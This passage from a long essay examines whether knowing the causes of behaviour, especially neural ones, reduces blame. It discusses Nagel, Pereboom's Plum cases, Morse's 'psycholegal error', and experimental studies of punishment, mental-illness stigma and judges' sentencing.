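But knowing what caused someone's cruelty doesn't seem to be enough to soften our blame. Suppose a biographer had traced Harris's cruelty just as convincingly to a pampered childhood in which nobody ever refused him anything. Few people would blame him less. People seem to soften because Harris was himself a victim. The philosopher Agule argues that blame and sympathy are both fitting in cases like this, and that they conflict. If so, Harris may deserve as much blame as he would if he had been pampered, although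 people have reasons to express it differently. This fits Watson's view that we see Harris as both a victim and a perpetrator without leaving the participant attitude.

Treating blame as a demand may also exempt the most evil people from it, if blame is appropriate only towards people who might respond to moral criticism. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson describes a television documentary about an American Nazi. He loathed the man, but did not see him as someone he could discuss right and wrong with. Watson did not claim to have resolved this tension. It may be enough that a person can understand the criticism, even if he would certainly reject it.

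### Nagel's view from outside

Cases like Harris's also make people think that, with the same parents, they might have turned out as he did. Thomas Nagel developed this worry in *Moral Luck* (1979). He starts from the ordinary idea that we should not blame people for what they do not control. People reproach a drunk driver mildly if he swerves onto an empty pavement, but they think he has done something terrible if he kills someone there, although he was equally reckless. A man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. People don't choose their temperaments either, and even their decisions have earlier causes.

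Nagel writes that if we take away everything a person does not control, what he is responsible for shrinks to "an extensionless point". Seen from outside, his actions are events and he is a thing. We can regret that he exists, but there no longer seems to be anyone to blame. Randomness would not change this, because random events are still only events. Nagel thinks we can't fully accept this external view, because each of us also sees himself from the inside as someone who acts, and we extend that view to other people.

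Nagel considers the reply that we should "brazen it out". On this view, circumstances made a murderer what he is, but he did become that person and commit the murder, so we can blame him for it. Nagel's only objection is that this doesn't explain why ordinary moral thinking leads so naturally to doubt.

Nagel's argument may seem convincing because it is easy to confuse controlling something with controlling everything it depends on. A pilot can control where her plane lands, though she controls neither the wind nor the quality of her flying lessons. We excuse people who don't control their actions, but Nagel's argument requires people to control all the causes of their actions, and by that standard the pilot does not control the landing either. Nagel would reply that the stronger requirement seems right when we think about particular cases. But someone who thinks about two drunk drivers,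 only one of whom hits a pedestrian, may well conclude that they deserve equal blame, rather than that neither deserves any.

The facts Nagel relies on are also common knowledge. Nobody chooses their parents, and a pedestrian may or may not be on the pavement when a car swerves onto it. If these facts undermine blame, people have overlooked the implications of something they already knew, and a better account of the brain would add little.

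### Mr Puppet and Professor Plum

Greene and Cohen illustrate the argument with an imaginary man, Mr Puppet, whom a group of scientists designs to become a criminal. They select all his genes and script every important event in his life. He commits a murder when a drug deal goes wrong. At the trial, the lead scientist explains that he chose a mother who would let the baby cry for hours, and told friends, teachers and enemies how to treat the boy. He says that some details did not go to plan (the boy wrote angry letters to his dead father a year early, for example), but that the method works on 95 per cent of the people he designs.

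Mr Puppet is as rational as any other murderer, so he is fully responsible under the law. Greene and Cohen think he deserves pity more than condemnation, because forces beyond his control shaped his beliefs and desires. They then ask how he differs from anyone else, since other people's genes and surroundings determine their actions too. They think it should not matter that nobody planned the result.

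The philosopher Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion by smaller steps. His 2014 version, in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, describes several cases in which a man called Plum kills a man called White for personal advantage. The cases differ only in the origin of Plum's selfish reasoning. In every case he meets the conditions compatibilists have proposed. The murder fits his character, no irresistible desire drives him, he would have held back if he had seen a strong enough reason to, and he can understand moral reasons.

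| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that alters his brain just before he deliberates | |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life | They act many years earlier |
| 3 | His community trained him before he was old enough to resist | The means are ordinary ones |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world | Nobody set out to make him selfish |

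Mr Puppet falls between cases 2 and 3, because his designers chose his genes and then relied on relatives and teachers.

Pereboom expects most people to agree that Plum is not responsible in case 1. Moving the intervention earlier does not seem to make Plum responsible, and neither does replacing neuroscience with training or removing the people who planned the result. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in case 4, and that nobody else is either if determinism is true. He means that nobody would deserve blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, but he leaves room for blame that aims at good effects.

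Determinism may matter less here than it seems to. Greene and Cohen remark that their scientists fail in one case out of twenty, and that this small element of chance does not seem to restore Mr Puppet's freedom. Alfred Mele raised a similar objection to Pereboom. If Plum would seem just as blameless after a manipulation that could have failed, then determinism can't be what excuses him. Pereboom can answer that Plum is excused because he was not the ultimate source of his decision, and that randomness would not make him the source either. But then blame assumes that people are the ultimate sources of what they do, which mechanism contradicts with or without randomness. If Pereboom is right that blame assumes this, the conceptual claim is true of deserved blame.

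### Is the designed man to blame?

Michael McKenna replied to Pereboom in 2008 by starting with case 4, in which Plum is an ordinary selfish murderer. Someone who has not already decided that determinism excuses people should think it at least possible that Plum is responsible. If nothing important differs between the cases, it is equally possible that he is responsible in case 1. Pereboom answered that people who are undecided about case 4 should let their clearer reaction to case 1 guide them. Both philosophers think that Plum is responsible in all the cases or in none, but they disagree about which case should guide our judgment.

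Others look for a difference between the cases. John Martin Fischer, whose view De Mesel summarises, requires that an action come from a process that responds to reasons and is the agent's own, which is meant to exclude manipulation. He does not require that the agent could have done otherwise. His view seems to work best for case 1. The button gives Plum a line of reasoning he would not otherwise have followed, minutes before he kills White, so he has no time to discover what happened or recover from it. In case 2 he has lived with his selfishness for decades, so he has had time to notice how it affects others and decide whether he minds.

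A defender of blame can therefore excuse Plum in case 1 and accept that he is responsible in case 2. This means accepting that a man can deserve blame even if someone designed him. We pity Mr Puppet, which seems to count against this, but he also had an upbringing cruel enough to explain our pity. To separate design from cruelty, suppose that the same scientists had given a man devoted parents and excellent schools, and had planned that he would murder an aunt for her money. It is much less obvious that he deserves pity.

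Greene and Cohen's notes support this suspicion. They discuss Mele's example of Ann, an ordinary good person, and Beth, whom someone has brainwashed to be exactly like Ann. Dennett argued that if Beth is as rational and open-minded as Ann, the two are equally free. Greene and Cohen accept that the two women are comparable, but they don't think the same reasoning applies to Mr Puppet, because the more they learn about his life, the less responsible he seems. Yet if outside control removes freedom, it should make Beth less free than Ann. The clearest difference between Beth and Mr Puppet is that she turned out well and he suffered.

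We may also excuse Plum partly because the scientists behind the crime give us someone else to be angry with. Pereboom tries to remove this effect by replacing them with a machine that came into existence by chance, and he thinks that Plum still isn't responsible. But case 1 then resembles a sudden brain disorder. As with Alex's tumour, we would want to know whether Plum could still control himself. If he could, as Pereboom stipulates, he seems less clearly blameless than he did when someone was pressing the button.

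This shows that people can have several reasons for pitying a manipulated man, and that not all of them apply to an ordinary thief. It doesn't prove that Plum is to blame in case 4.

### Morse's psycholegal error

Stephen Morse would say that anyone who excuses Mr Puppet because of what caused his behaviour is making a mistake. In a 2004 paper that Greene and Cohen quote, he calls it the "fundamental psycholegal error", the belief that a cause, especially an abnormal one, is an excuse in itself. Morse complains that people who make this error try to invent a new excuse whenever someone discovers a new syndrome. But brain events cause every action, including the most carefully planned crime, so if causes excused people, everyone would have an excuse. In Morse's view, a syndrome excuses only if it sufficiently reduces a person's rationality in the situation. The M'Naghten test for insanity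 similarly requires "a defect of reason, from disease of the mind", so a disease without the defect is not enough.

Greene and Cohen agree with Morse about the law, but argue that the "error" he describes reflects what people really care about. They suggest that most people care about a lack of rationality only as a sign that the crime wasn't really the defendant's doing. Their evidence is that punishing Mr Puppet still seems unfair even though he is fully rational.

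Whether most people think this way is a question for experiments. Even if they do, blame may not require thinking this way. Many gamblers feel that red is due after a long run of black, but they are mistaken about chance. People may likewise be wrong to feel that a visible cause excuses someone. Greene and Cohen also reply that the law keeps its legitimacy only if it reflects society's moral intuitions. That gives legislators a reason to care about the intuition, but it doesn't show that the intuition is correct. Greene and Cohen themselves think the belief in free will behind it is an illusion.

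### What the client needs to know

To blame the bookkeeper fairly, the client needs to know that she meant to take the money and knew it was his. He also needs to know that nobody forced her, that she could understand why it was wrong, and that she could have responded to a good reason to stop. He can learn most of this from the false entry, her messages and what she says when he confronts her. A brain scan would help if he suspected a seizure or a tumour. A complete account of her neurons would not make any of these facts false, and it would probably help confirm them.

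Philosophers still disagree about whether blame requires more than this. Kant and Steward think earlier events must not have settled her choice, and Pereboom thinks she must have been the ultimate source of her decision. How much this disagreement matters depends on the kind of blame. The client can judge that she wronged him, resent it and demand his money back without assuming that she created her own character. It is harder to say that she deserves to suffer, even if her suffering would help nobody, while admitting that she would have been honest if she had had different genes and parents.

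Strawson thought these responses belong together, and described our readiness to let an offender suffer as "all of a piece" with resentment and indignation. Watson was less sure. He hoped one could reject retribution and keep the idea of responsibility, but found it hard to say what calling a criminal responsible would then mean. The client could want an explanation and an apology from the bookkeeper without wanting her to suffer, which suggests at least part of an answer.

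## Do people blame less in experiments when they are shown the mechanism?

Greene and Cohen predicted that jurors who understood the brain would stop asking what an offender deserves. Psychologists and philosophers have since tested the idea on a small scale.

A reader may infer from a description of neurons that something was wrong with the bookkeeper's brain, or that she would have taken the money regardless of what she wanted. If he then blames her less, he may be responding to that inference rather than to the description itself.

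### A chemical imbalance or abusive parents

In *Explaining Away Responsibility*, Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005) wrote short stories about people who behaved badly and gave college students and suburban residents questionnaires about them. Some stories traced the behaviour to a physiological cause, such as a chemical imbalance, and others to an experience, such as having abusive parents. The researchers also varied what proportion of people with that cause behave this way, and whether the prospect of punishment would change the behaviour.

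Participants excused people more readily when the cause was physiological. They were also more likely to call the behaviour "automatic", and less likely to think that willpower or character influenced it.

Uniformity, meaning how many of the people with a condition commit the crime, had a smaller effect than the kind of cause. If people excuse an act because its cause made it inevitable, uniformity should have had a large effect, since someone who hears that everyone with a certain condition commits a certain crime has more reason to think the crime inevitable than someone who hears that a few do. Participants seem to have cared less about how reliably the cause produced the behaviour than about whether the cause was in the body.

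Whether punishment would deter the behaviour made a significant difference only when the cause was physiological. Perhaps participants assumed that someone with abusive parents could respond to a threat, but were unsure whether someone with a chemical imbalance could. If so, they were using something like Dennett's test of whether behaviour is sensitive to reasons.

The word "imbalance" also implies that something is wrong. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a related set of experiments on beliefs rather than blame, suggests how much this can matter. Participants thought that a brain-based explanation of a religious, moral or scientific belief supported the belief if the brain mechanism was working normally, but not if it was malfunctioning. This was because the mechanism was malfunctioning, not because the malfunction was rare. So people who excuse a man for his chemical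 imbalance might not excuse a man whose ordinary brain an expert has described in detail.

### Prison sentences after a neuroscience article

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, did not describe anything unusual about the offender's brain. They gave participants a text about human behaviour in general and then asked them to sentence a man who had beaten another man to death. (The figures here are from the original paper, to which the journal later published a *Corrigendum*.)

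The researchers designed the case to isolate retribution, much like the thought experiment in which a judge can send a rapist who is no longer dangerous to a tropical island. The killer first undergoes two years of treatment that almost always works. The prosecution and the defence agree that he will not offend again and that detaining him any longer would deter nobody else. Participants then choose how much more time he should spend in prison, on a seven-point scale from none (1) to life without parole (7), with five years at 3 and ten years at 4. Since more prison would prevent no crime, a participant who chooses it presumably thinks the man deserves it.

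In one experiment, 46 students read one of two passages from Francis Crick's *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994). In one passage, Crick rejects free will and, as Shariff recounts, concludes that "you" are nothing but a pack of neurons. The other passage had nothing to do with free will. On average, students who read the first passage chose a prison sentence of about five years (2.91 on the response scale), and those who read the second chose about ten (3.96).

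Crick was openly arguing for a conclusion, so the researchers tried a subtler text on 88 other students. One group read two articles, formatted like science magazine pages, about brain-imaging research in which people's movements did not match their sense of consciously intending them. The other group read about nuclear power and headache remedies. None of the articles mentioned free will, morality or responsibility. The neuroscience group again gave shorter sentences, 3.10 against 3.83. They also rated the killer less deserving of blame, at 5.48 against 6.03 on a scale where 7 means "completely deserving".

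This is the most direct evidence for the psychological claim, but the change was small. People who had read the neuroscience still rated the killer well towards the blameworthy end of the scale. On average, they also still wanted him to spend about five years in prison, even though this would benefit no one.

It is also unclear which part of the neuroscience made the difference. A New Hampshire Public Radio commentary (2014) pointed out that if determinism was responsible, an article about neuroscience that isn't deterministic should have a different effect. The choice of brain research may matter more than determinism. Someone who reads that the brain starts a movement before the person is aware of intending it may conclude that intentions have no effect, which is a much stronger claim than that intentions have a physical basis. An article that traced a woman's decision to move her hand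 through her brain, and showed how a different decision would have changed the movement, would have been a cleaner test.

A last experiment followed students through ten weeks of an introductory neuroscience course. The average sentence they gave fell significantly, from 3.41 to 2.91. In a geography course it fell from 3.32 to 3.08, which was not significant. But the two drops did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.64), so the experiment does not show that learning neuroscience made students more lenient. Neuroscience students who thought they had learned more about the brain reduced their sentences more, but their grades did not predict any change. The students who became more lenient may have been those who felt they understood the brain, whether or not they did.

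### Does changing the belief change the judgement?

Shariff and colleagues thought their texts worked by weakening belief in free will. They had first asked 244 Americans, recruited online, how strongly they agreed with statements such as "People have complete control over the decisions they make". Those who agreed more strongly also gave more support to retributive punishment (standardised coefficient 0.24), but not to punishment aimed at good consequences (−0.02). This fits Greene and Cohen's view that only retribution depends on free will. But the coefficient for retribution fell to 0.16 once the researchers allowed for other differences between people, and conservative views on social issues predicted support for retribution about twice as strongly as belief in free will did.

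For this explanation to hold, the text has to change what readers believe about free will, and that change has to affect how they judge the killer. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, tested both steps in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They gathered 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, that had tried to raise or lower belief in free will or determinism. Their search ended in August 2019.

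The texts and videos did reduce belief in free will, but only modestly. People who had seen a case against free will scored, on average, 0.29 standard deviations lower on belief in it than people in the comparison groups. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person who had seen the case would be more sceptical than a random person from the comparison groups about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The Crick passage had a smaller effect of 0.17, or about 55 times in 100. Published experiments reported an average effect more than twice as large as unpublished ones, so someone who read only the journals would overestimate how easily people change their minds.

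Genschow and colleagues found no evidence for the second part. In their meta-analysis, they looked for effects of these texts on cheating, conformity, helpfulness and punishment (which nine of the experiments measured), and concluded that they could not show any. They also describe work by Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), who lowered participants' belief in free will and found no effect on their judgements of blame or their punishment of others.

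On a widely used questionnaire, the texts slightly reduced belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. This reduction was at least as large as the reduction in belief in free will. But Genschow and colleagues could not show that readers punished any less, which is awkward for Greene and Cohen, who thought that people direct blame at a self apart from the brain.

Belief in free will may still influence blame, but too weakly for such experiments to detect. Suppose blame follows belief in free will as closely as support for retribution did in the survey, and the whole connection is causal. Someone whose belief fell by one standard deviation would then blame 0.24 standard deviations less. The average text lowers belief by only 0.29 standard deviations, so it would lower blame by 0.29 × 0.24, or about 0.07 standard deviations. A researcher would need around 3,200 people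 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the result with the magazine articles. Blame fell by about half a standard deviation, seven times as much as it should have if the articles worked by lowering belief in free will. The fall in belief was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Either chance exaggerated the result, which happens easily with 88 students, or the articles changed something other than a general belief in free will, such as how much the students thought this killer's intentions had to do with what he did.

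Even the effect on belief may not last. It was 0.38 when researchers measured it straight after the text and 0.21 when they measured it after participants had done another task, although the experiments also differed in other ways. Genschow, Protzko and Braem point out in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will over time?* that reading such a text may not change anyone's beliefs beyond a single laboratory session. Reading a magazine article for ten minutes is also a poor substitute for what Greene and Cohen had in mind, which was growing up with brain scanners in the classroom.

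### Murder in a deterministic universe

Other researchers avoid this problem by asking people to suppose that the science is complete. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe did this in 2007 with students at the University of Utah. They described Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything, including every decision. In Universe B, earlier events cause everything except human decisions. Nearly all the students thought that our universe was more like B, which supports Greene and Cohen's suggestion that people think of the mind as an uncaused causer.

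Nichols and Knobe asked some students whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no. Other students read about Bill, a man in Universe A. He wants to be with his secretary, so he sets up a device that burns down his house and kills his wife and three children. Of these students, 72 per cent said he was fully morally responsible.

So most people seem to hold both that nobody in such a universe is responsible and that Bill is. As Kimbrough explains, Nichols and Knobe thought the answers about Bill might be "performance errors", meaning that strong emotion stops people from applying their own idea of responsibility correctly. In support, they compared two other crimes in a deterministic universe. Of the people asked, 64 per cent said that a rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23 per cent said so of a man who cheated on his taxes.

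The comparison shows that emotion influences the answers, but not that it distorts them. People may answer the abstract question badly because they have never had to consider a universe like A, whereas they have often had to decide whether someone is to blame. Greene and Cohen's forecast is also about jurors, who always judge a particular defendant. If people respond to real trials as they responded to Bill, jurors could accept determinism and still convict murderers in good conscience. They might be more lenient with the bookkeeper, because her crime is closer to tax fraud, but her client would probably not be more lenient.

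The description of Universe A doesn't mention neurons, so it tests the effect of determinism, not mechanism. In another study from 2007, Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran kept the determinism and changed only the kind of cause. Some participants read that chemical reactions and neural processes completely cause people's decisions, and others read that thoughts, desires and plans do. In both versions, earlier events caused those processes or thoughts. Participants who read the psychological version were more willing to call people free and responsible.

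Determinism can't explain that difference, because it was the same in both versions. The participants seem to have reacted to the neural wording, as those in Monterosso's study reacted to a cause in the body. This gives some support to the psychological claim. It also raises the question of why neurons should matter, if people can accept that their own desires determine what they do.

### Do people think that decisions do nothing?

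In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, Murray and Nahmias (2012) proposed that people confuse determinism with bypassing, in which a person's wishes have no effect on what she does. They suggested that people who read about a deterministic universe often imagine that someone like the bookkeeper would take the money whatever she wanted. Readers would be right to excuse such a person, but under determinism her wish can still be one of the causes of the theft.

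To test this, Murray and Nahmias asked participants whether what people decide, want or believe in a deterministic universe affects what they do. Participants who denied that anyone there was responsible tended to say that decisions had no effect. Most of those who did not make this mistake thought that people in a deterministic universe could be free and responsible. Other researchers have also found that many people think decisions have no effect in such a universe. This is a strange view, because we ordinarily think that what someone orders at a restaurant depends on what they want.

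If Murray and Nahmias are right, the experiments give little support to the conceptual claim, because people withdraw blame only when they misunderstand the mechanism. Explaining the mechanism better could lead them to blame again.

The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Derk Pereboom objected that an incompatibilist might give the same answers to these questions without being confused. Someone who thinks that decisions in Universe A only pass on the influence of earlier events might agree that those decisions have "no effect", meaning that they add nothing of their own.

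David Rose and Shaun Nichols replied in 2013 that Murray and Nahmias had the causal order backwards. People might first conclude that nobody in Universe A is free or responsible, and then infer that decisions there have no effect. Either order would produce the same correlation between the two answers, so Rose and Nichols compared statistical models of both and found that their data better fitted the order they had proposed.

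Such models are weak evidence when participants answer all the questions in one sitting. A better test of whether A causes B is to change A and see what happens to B. The study with neural and psychological wording comes close to this. Participants in the psychological version read that thoughts, desires and plans cause behaviour, which leaves little room for bypassing, and more of them said that people were responsible. We would expect this result if the fear of bypassing was making people deny responsibility. It isn't conclusive, because the wording may have had other effects. Desires, for example, may seem more like part of a person than chemical reactions do.

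Correcting the confusion might not make everyone a compatibilist. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* examines the dispute between Strawson and the incompatibilists about what "could have done otherwise" means. Researchers drew people's attention to the difference between a conditional ability, to act differently if something beforehand had been different, and the stronger ability that incompatibilists require. People then tended to say that determinism rules out free will and moral responsibility. They may have discovered what they had always assumed, or picked up a new standard from the experimenters.

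### A scanner that is never wrong

In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson describe a future brain scanner worn as a lightweight cap. Neuroscientists who watch the scan know what the wearer will think, decide and do before she is aware of deciding. Nahmias had already imagined such a scanner in work with Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter. Their paper *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014) reports that most people do not see perfect prediction as a threat to free will unless they suspect that someone is also manipulating the person's behaviour.

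This is close to Greene and Cohen's transparent bottleneck, but people did not react as Greene and Cohen expected. Nahmias and Thompson suggest this is because most people have no definite theory of what decisions consist of. Someone who never assumed that her decisions were independent of her brain doesn't have to revise a belief when she learns that they depend on it.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, doubted that participants had accepted the story. They tested it again with 102 people. Some read that neuroscientists correctly predict that a woman called Jill will vote for Green for governor. The others read that neuroscientists alter her brain so that she votes for someone else. Of those who read about the prediction, 94 per cent said that she chose freely, compared with none of those who read about the manipulation.

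Rose and colleagues then asked whether Jill could still have chosen differently. They thought participants who accepted the perfect predictions should say no. They repeated the experiment with 119 people and a simpler choice, in which Jill presses a button with her left or right hand. The table gives the share who answered yes, excluding the few participants who called the predicted Jill unfree or the manipulated Jill free.

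| Question | Vote predicted | Vote manipulated | Button predicted | Button manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could she have chosen differently after the pattern of brain activity occurred? | 69% | 12% | 24% | 29% |
| Could she have chosen differently when she became aware of her choice? | 81% | 26% | 51% | 22% |
| Could she have changed her mind at that point? | 84% | 21% | 62% | 28% |

Rose and colleagues conclude that people read their own idea of free will into the story, and call Jill free because they do not really believe that her brain activity settled what she would do. If so, the earlier result does not show that people think free will is compatible with perfect prediction.

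Participants who answered "yes" to these questions may still have accepted the prediction. If a friend predicts with certainty that you will order the soup, you could still have ordered the salad, in the ordinary sense that nothing would have stopped you if you had wanted it. Many participants may have meant "could have" only in this sense when they answered about Jill. In the manipulated cases the scientists would have stopped her, which would explain why fewer people said yes.

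The button experiment gives a more serious reason for doubt. When the scientists only predicted Jill's choice, 97 per cent of people said that she freely chose her left hand. But only 24 per cent of those people thought that she could have used her right hand once the brain activity had occurred. About three-quarters therefore called her choice free while accepting that her brain had already settled it. This strongly supports the view of Nahmias and his colleagues, although some of these people went on to say that she could have changed her mind later.

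Rose and colleagues tried to rule out the ordinary sense of "could" by asking whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use her right hand. On average, people who had read about prediction agreed (5.23 on a seven-point scale) and people who had read about manipulation disagreed (3.12). This is their best evidence, because most people who accept that the pattern predicts a left-handed press with complete accuracy should not think that the same pattern could go with a right-handed one.

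Their last experiment was less successful. They asked 105 people to imagine that the universe starts again just before Jill decides, with everything the same, and to estimate the chance that she uses her right hand this time. Rose and colleagues counted any answer other than 0 or 100 per cent as a sign of belief in chance. In the prediction version, 69 per cent gave such an answer, compared with 48 per cent in the manipulation version. But the average estimate in the manipulation version was 54 per cent, even though the scientists had made her use her left hand. Many participants must have misunderstood either the story or the question. Rose and colleagues also counted 100 per cent as a determinist's answer, although a determinist should expect her to use her left hand again.

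Jill does nothing wrong in any of these stories, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would assign blame. The client might find it easier to say that Jill pressed a button freely than to say that the bookkeeper deserves prison.

Even if Rose and colleagues are right about what people assume, that does not support Greene and Cohen's forecast. Participants read about the causes and could still see the text while they answered, but most still treated Jill as free. Rose and colleagues expect this to continue however good the predictions become. They compare it with how people think about evolution. In one experiment, professional scientists who had to answer quickly tended to accept statements such as that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life, although they knew better. A juror could likewise accept everything an expert witness says about the defendant's brain and still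 think, when voting to convict, that he could have decided not to commit the crime.

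## What do biological explanations do to blame in clinics and courts?

Psychiatrists explain depression to patients in terms of brain chemistry, and defence lawyers show judges scans of their clients' brains. People in clinics and courts have heard such explanations for decades, so their reactions may be a better test of Greene and Cohen's forecast than those of students who have read one article. Most researchers still use invented patients and offenders, but some have presented these cases to practising clinicians and trial judges.

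### Less blame, more pessimism

Some people hoped that biological explanations would end the idea that mental illness comes from a weak will or a bad character. Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener (2013), in *The ‘side effects’ of medicalization*, combined 28 experiments on the effects of telling people that a disorder has a biological cause. Blame fell by 0.32 standard deviations, which means that a random person who had heard the biological explanation would blame the patient less than a random person from the comparison group about 59% of the time. But pessimism about the patient's recovery rose by 0.26 standard deviations.

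Those experiments included genetic, brain-based and general biological explanations. Loughman and Haslam (2018), in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, looked only at explanations that refer to the brain or nervous system, such as a brain disease or a chemical imbalance. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations.

| Reaction to the patient | Any biological explanation (Kvaale and colleagues) | Brain explanation only (Loughman and Haslam) |
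|---|---|---|
| Blame | −0.32 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Pessimism about recovery | +0.26 | +0.32 |
| Belief that the patient is dangerous | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Wish to keep a distance | No typical effect | +0.22 |

Kvaale and colleagues warn that publication bias might explain their result on dangerousness.

Loughman and Haslam conclude that brain explanations do not reduce blame. Their evidence is thin, because only four experiments measured blame and the true effect could plausibly lie between −0.73 and +0.26. That range includes the reduction Kvaale and colleagues found. In surveys of what people already believe, Kvaale, Gottdiener and Haslam (2013, *Biogenetic explanations and stigma*) found that people who believe in biological causes tend to blame patients slightly less (a correlation of −0.19). Loughman and Haslam found no such link for brain explanations, but their range again includes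 the earlier figure.

The patients in these studies had mostly done nothing wrong. Participants blamed them for being ill, and Loughman and Haslam counted any feeling of responsibility, blame or anger towards the patient as blame. The studies therefore support the psychological claim only indirectly, and are better evidence about what else changes when blame falls.

### Why less blame can mean worse treatment

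Nick Haslam and Erlend Kvaale explain these results with their mixed-blessings model. People who hear that a disorder is biological think the patient can't control it, so they blame her less. But they also tend to think of a biological cause as a hidden, unchanging essence that makes her a different kind of person. They therefore expect her not to recover, and they believe the stereotype that people like her are dangerous.

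Loughman and Haslam also consider the simpler explanation that the same belief lowers blame and raises fear. If a patient's brain controls her behaviour and she does not, she is less at fault, but nobody can rely on her either. If the client learns that a brain disorder made the bookkeeper steal, he may stop resenting her, but he now has no reason to trust her promise not to steal again. While he still blamed her, an apology and repayment might have persuaded him to take her back.

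This is roughly the change from Strawson's participant attitude to the objective attitude, and it shows that people can lose something when others stop blaming them. The forged letter would have cleared the bookkeeper without making her seem less reliable, but a brain disorder clears her by casting doubt on her self-control, and that doubt affects how people treat her long afterwards.

The pessimism is often mistaken, because biological causes can be easier to remove than psychological ones. Surgeons twice ended Alex's sexual interest in children by cutting out a tumour, whereas someone who had learned the same interest over many years might never lose it.

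### Clinicians' empathy

*Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy* (Lebowitz and Ahn, 2014) reports three studies of clinicians, who know more about mental disorders than the public. The studies had 132, 105 and 106 participants, who were American psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other mental health professionals. They read about invented patients with schizophrenia, social phobia, depression or obsessive–compulsive disorder. For each disorder, they read about one patient whose symptoms the researchers attributed to genes and neurobiology, and another whose symptoms the researchers attributed to life events. The clinicians then rated how well words such as "warm" and "compassionate" described their feelings towards each patient.

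In Lebowitz and Ahn's studies, clinicians felt less empathy for patients when the explanation was biological, whether or not the clinicians were medical doctors. In the third study every patient had both kinds of explanation, and clinicians still felt less empathy when the biological part predominated. They also expected psychotherapy to work less well for these patients. Lebowitz and Ahn worry that this expectation could come true, because patients tend to do worse when their therapists expect little or feel little empathy.

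Clinicians may have felt more empathy after reading about a patient's life, much as people soften towards Robert Harris when they hear about his childhood. The comparison therefore does not show that biological explanations lower empathy below what clinicians would have felt with no explanation. Lebowitz and Ahn acknowledge this, and that they did not measure blame. Clinicians may have blamed the patients little to begin with, since the patients had symptoms and had not wronged anyone.

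Even so, the result counts against the hope, shared by Spinoza and by Greene and Cohen, that people who see the causes of behaviour will become kinder. Whether they do seems to depend on which causes they see. A clinician can sympathise much more easily with a history of bullying than with a list of genetic risk factors.

### Genes for kindness

Lebowitz, Tabb and Appelbaum (2019), in *Asymmetrical genetic attributions for prosocial versus antisocial behavior*, asked whether blame also affects how people explain behaviour. They told participants about someone who behaved either well or badly in the same situation, and asked how far genes had caused the behaviour. In the first study, participants gave genes an average rating of 3.15 for good behaviour and 2.29 for bad, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The gap also appeared when the researchers described a woman called Jane only as "kind, generous,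 and caring" or as "mean, selfish, and uncaring". Across six studies, the last about violent crimes, people consistently saw less genetic influence on bad behaviour.

Nobody in these studies had a scientific reason to think that kindness is more heritable than meanness. Lebowitz and colleagues suggest that people resist genetic explanations of wrongdoing because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible and such explanations seem to offer an excuse. A juror who is already angry with a defendant might doubt a genetics expert whom he would have believed if the expert were explaining a hero's behaviour. Greene and Cohen assume that jurors will accept a biological explanation and then stop blaming the defendant, but some jurors may reject the explanation because they already blame him.

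To test this, the researchers also asked 608 people how responsible Jane was. Participants held her more responsible when she behaved badly (6.44 against 6.20), and a statistical analysis suggested that this partly explained why they saw less genetic influence. But it explained only about 0.06 points of the 0.72-point gap. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who thinks genes had little to do with Jane's behaviour has more reason to hold her responsible.

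A later study by the same researchers makes the explanation less certain. They asked people about things they had done and were proud or ashamed of. PsyPost's *People attribute prosocial behaviors to genetics more strongly than antisocial ones* (2022) reports that participants again gave genes a larger role in their good behaviour than in their bad behaviour, but held themselves equally responsible for both. The researchers suggest that people may have recalled only acts for which they had already accepted responsibility.

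The wish to blame someone can probably distort people's beliefs about what caused the behaviour, but not by much. In one study, researchers told some participants forcefully that genes had caused Jane's behaviour and told others that genes had not. This changed ratings of the genes' role by 2.7 points, ten times the effect of whether Jane had behaved well or badly. Most people who hear strong evidence of a genetic cause seem to accept much of it, even when the behaviour is bad.

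The researchers also note that in most experiments, genetic explanations of crime have not changed how people punish it. This is more puzzling if jurors mostly believe the geneticist, because they must then have some other reason for punishing as before. One possibility, which Lebowitz and colleagues take from earlier research, is that an abusive childhood, unlike a gene, makes an offender look like a victim. Another is that people agree with Morse that a cause is not an excuse.

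### A psychopath before 181 judges

Judges are supposed to know the legal difference between a cause and an excuse. Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, gave 181 US state trial judges an invented case, based on a real one, in which a psychopath had committed a brutal aggravated battery. All the judges were told of his psychopathy, and about half also read expert testimony about its biological cause. Stanford Law School's *How genetic explanations for violent behavior influence criminal sentencing* (2012) describes that cause as a gene linked to aggressive behaviour.

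Judges who did not read about the biology sentenced him to 13.93 years on average, and those who did sentenced him to 12.83. The proportion who listed at least one mitigating factor rose from 29.7 to 47.8 per cent. Most judges (86.7 per cent) also listed aggravating factors. According to Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains*, judges tended to consider the man dangerous whether or not they had read the biological evidence. One judge quoted by the British Psychological Society decided that "these factors balance out".

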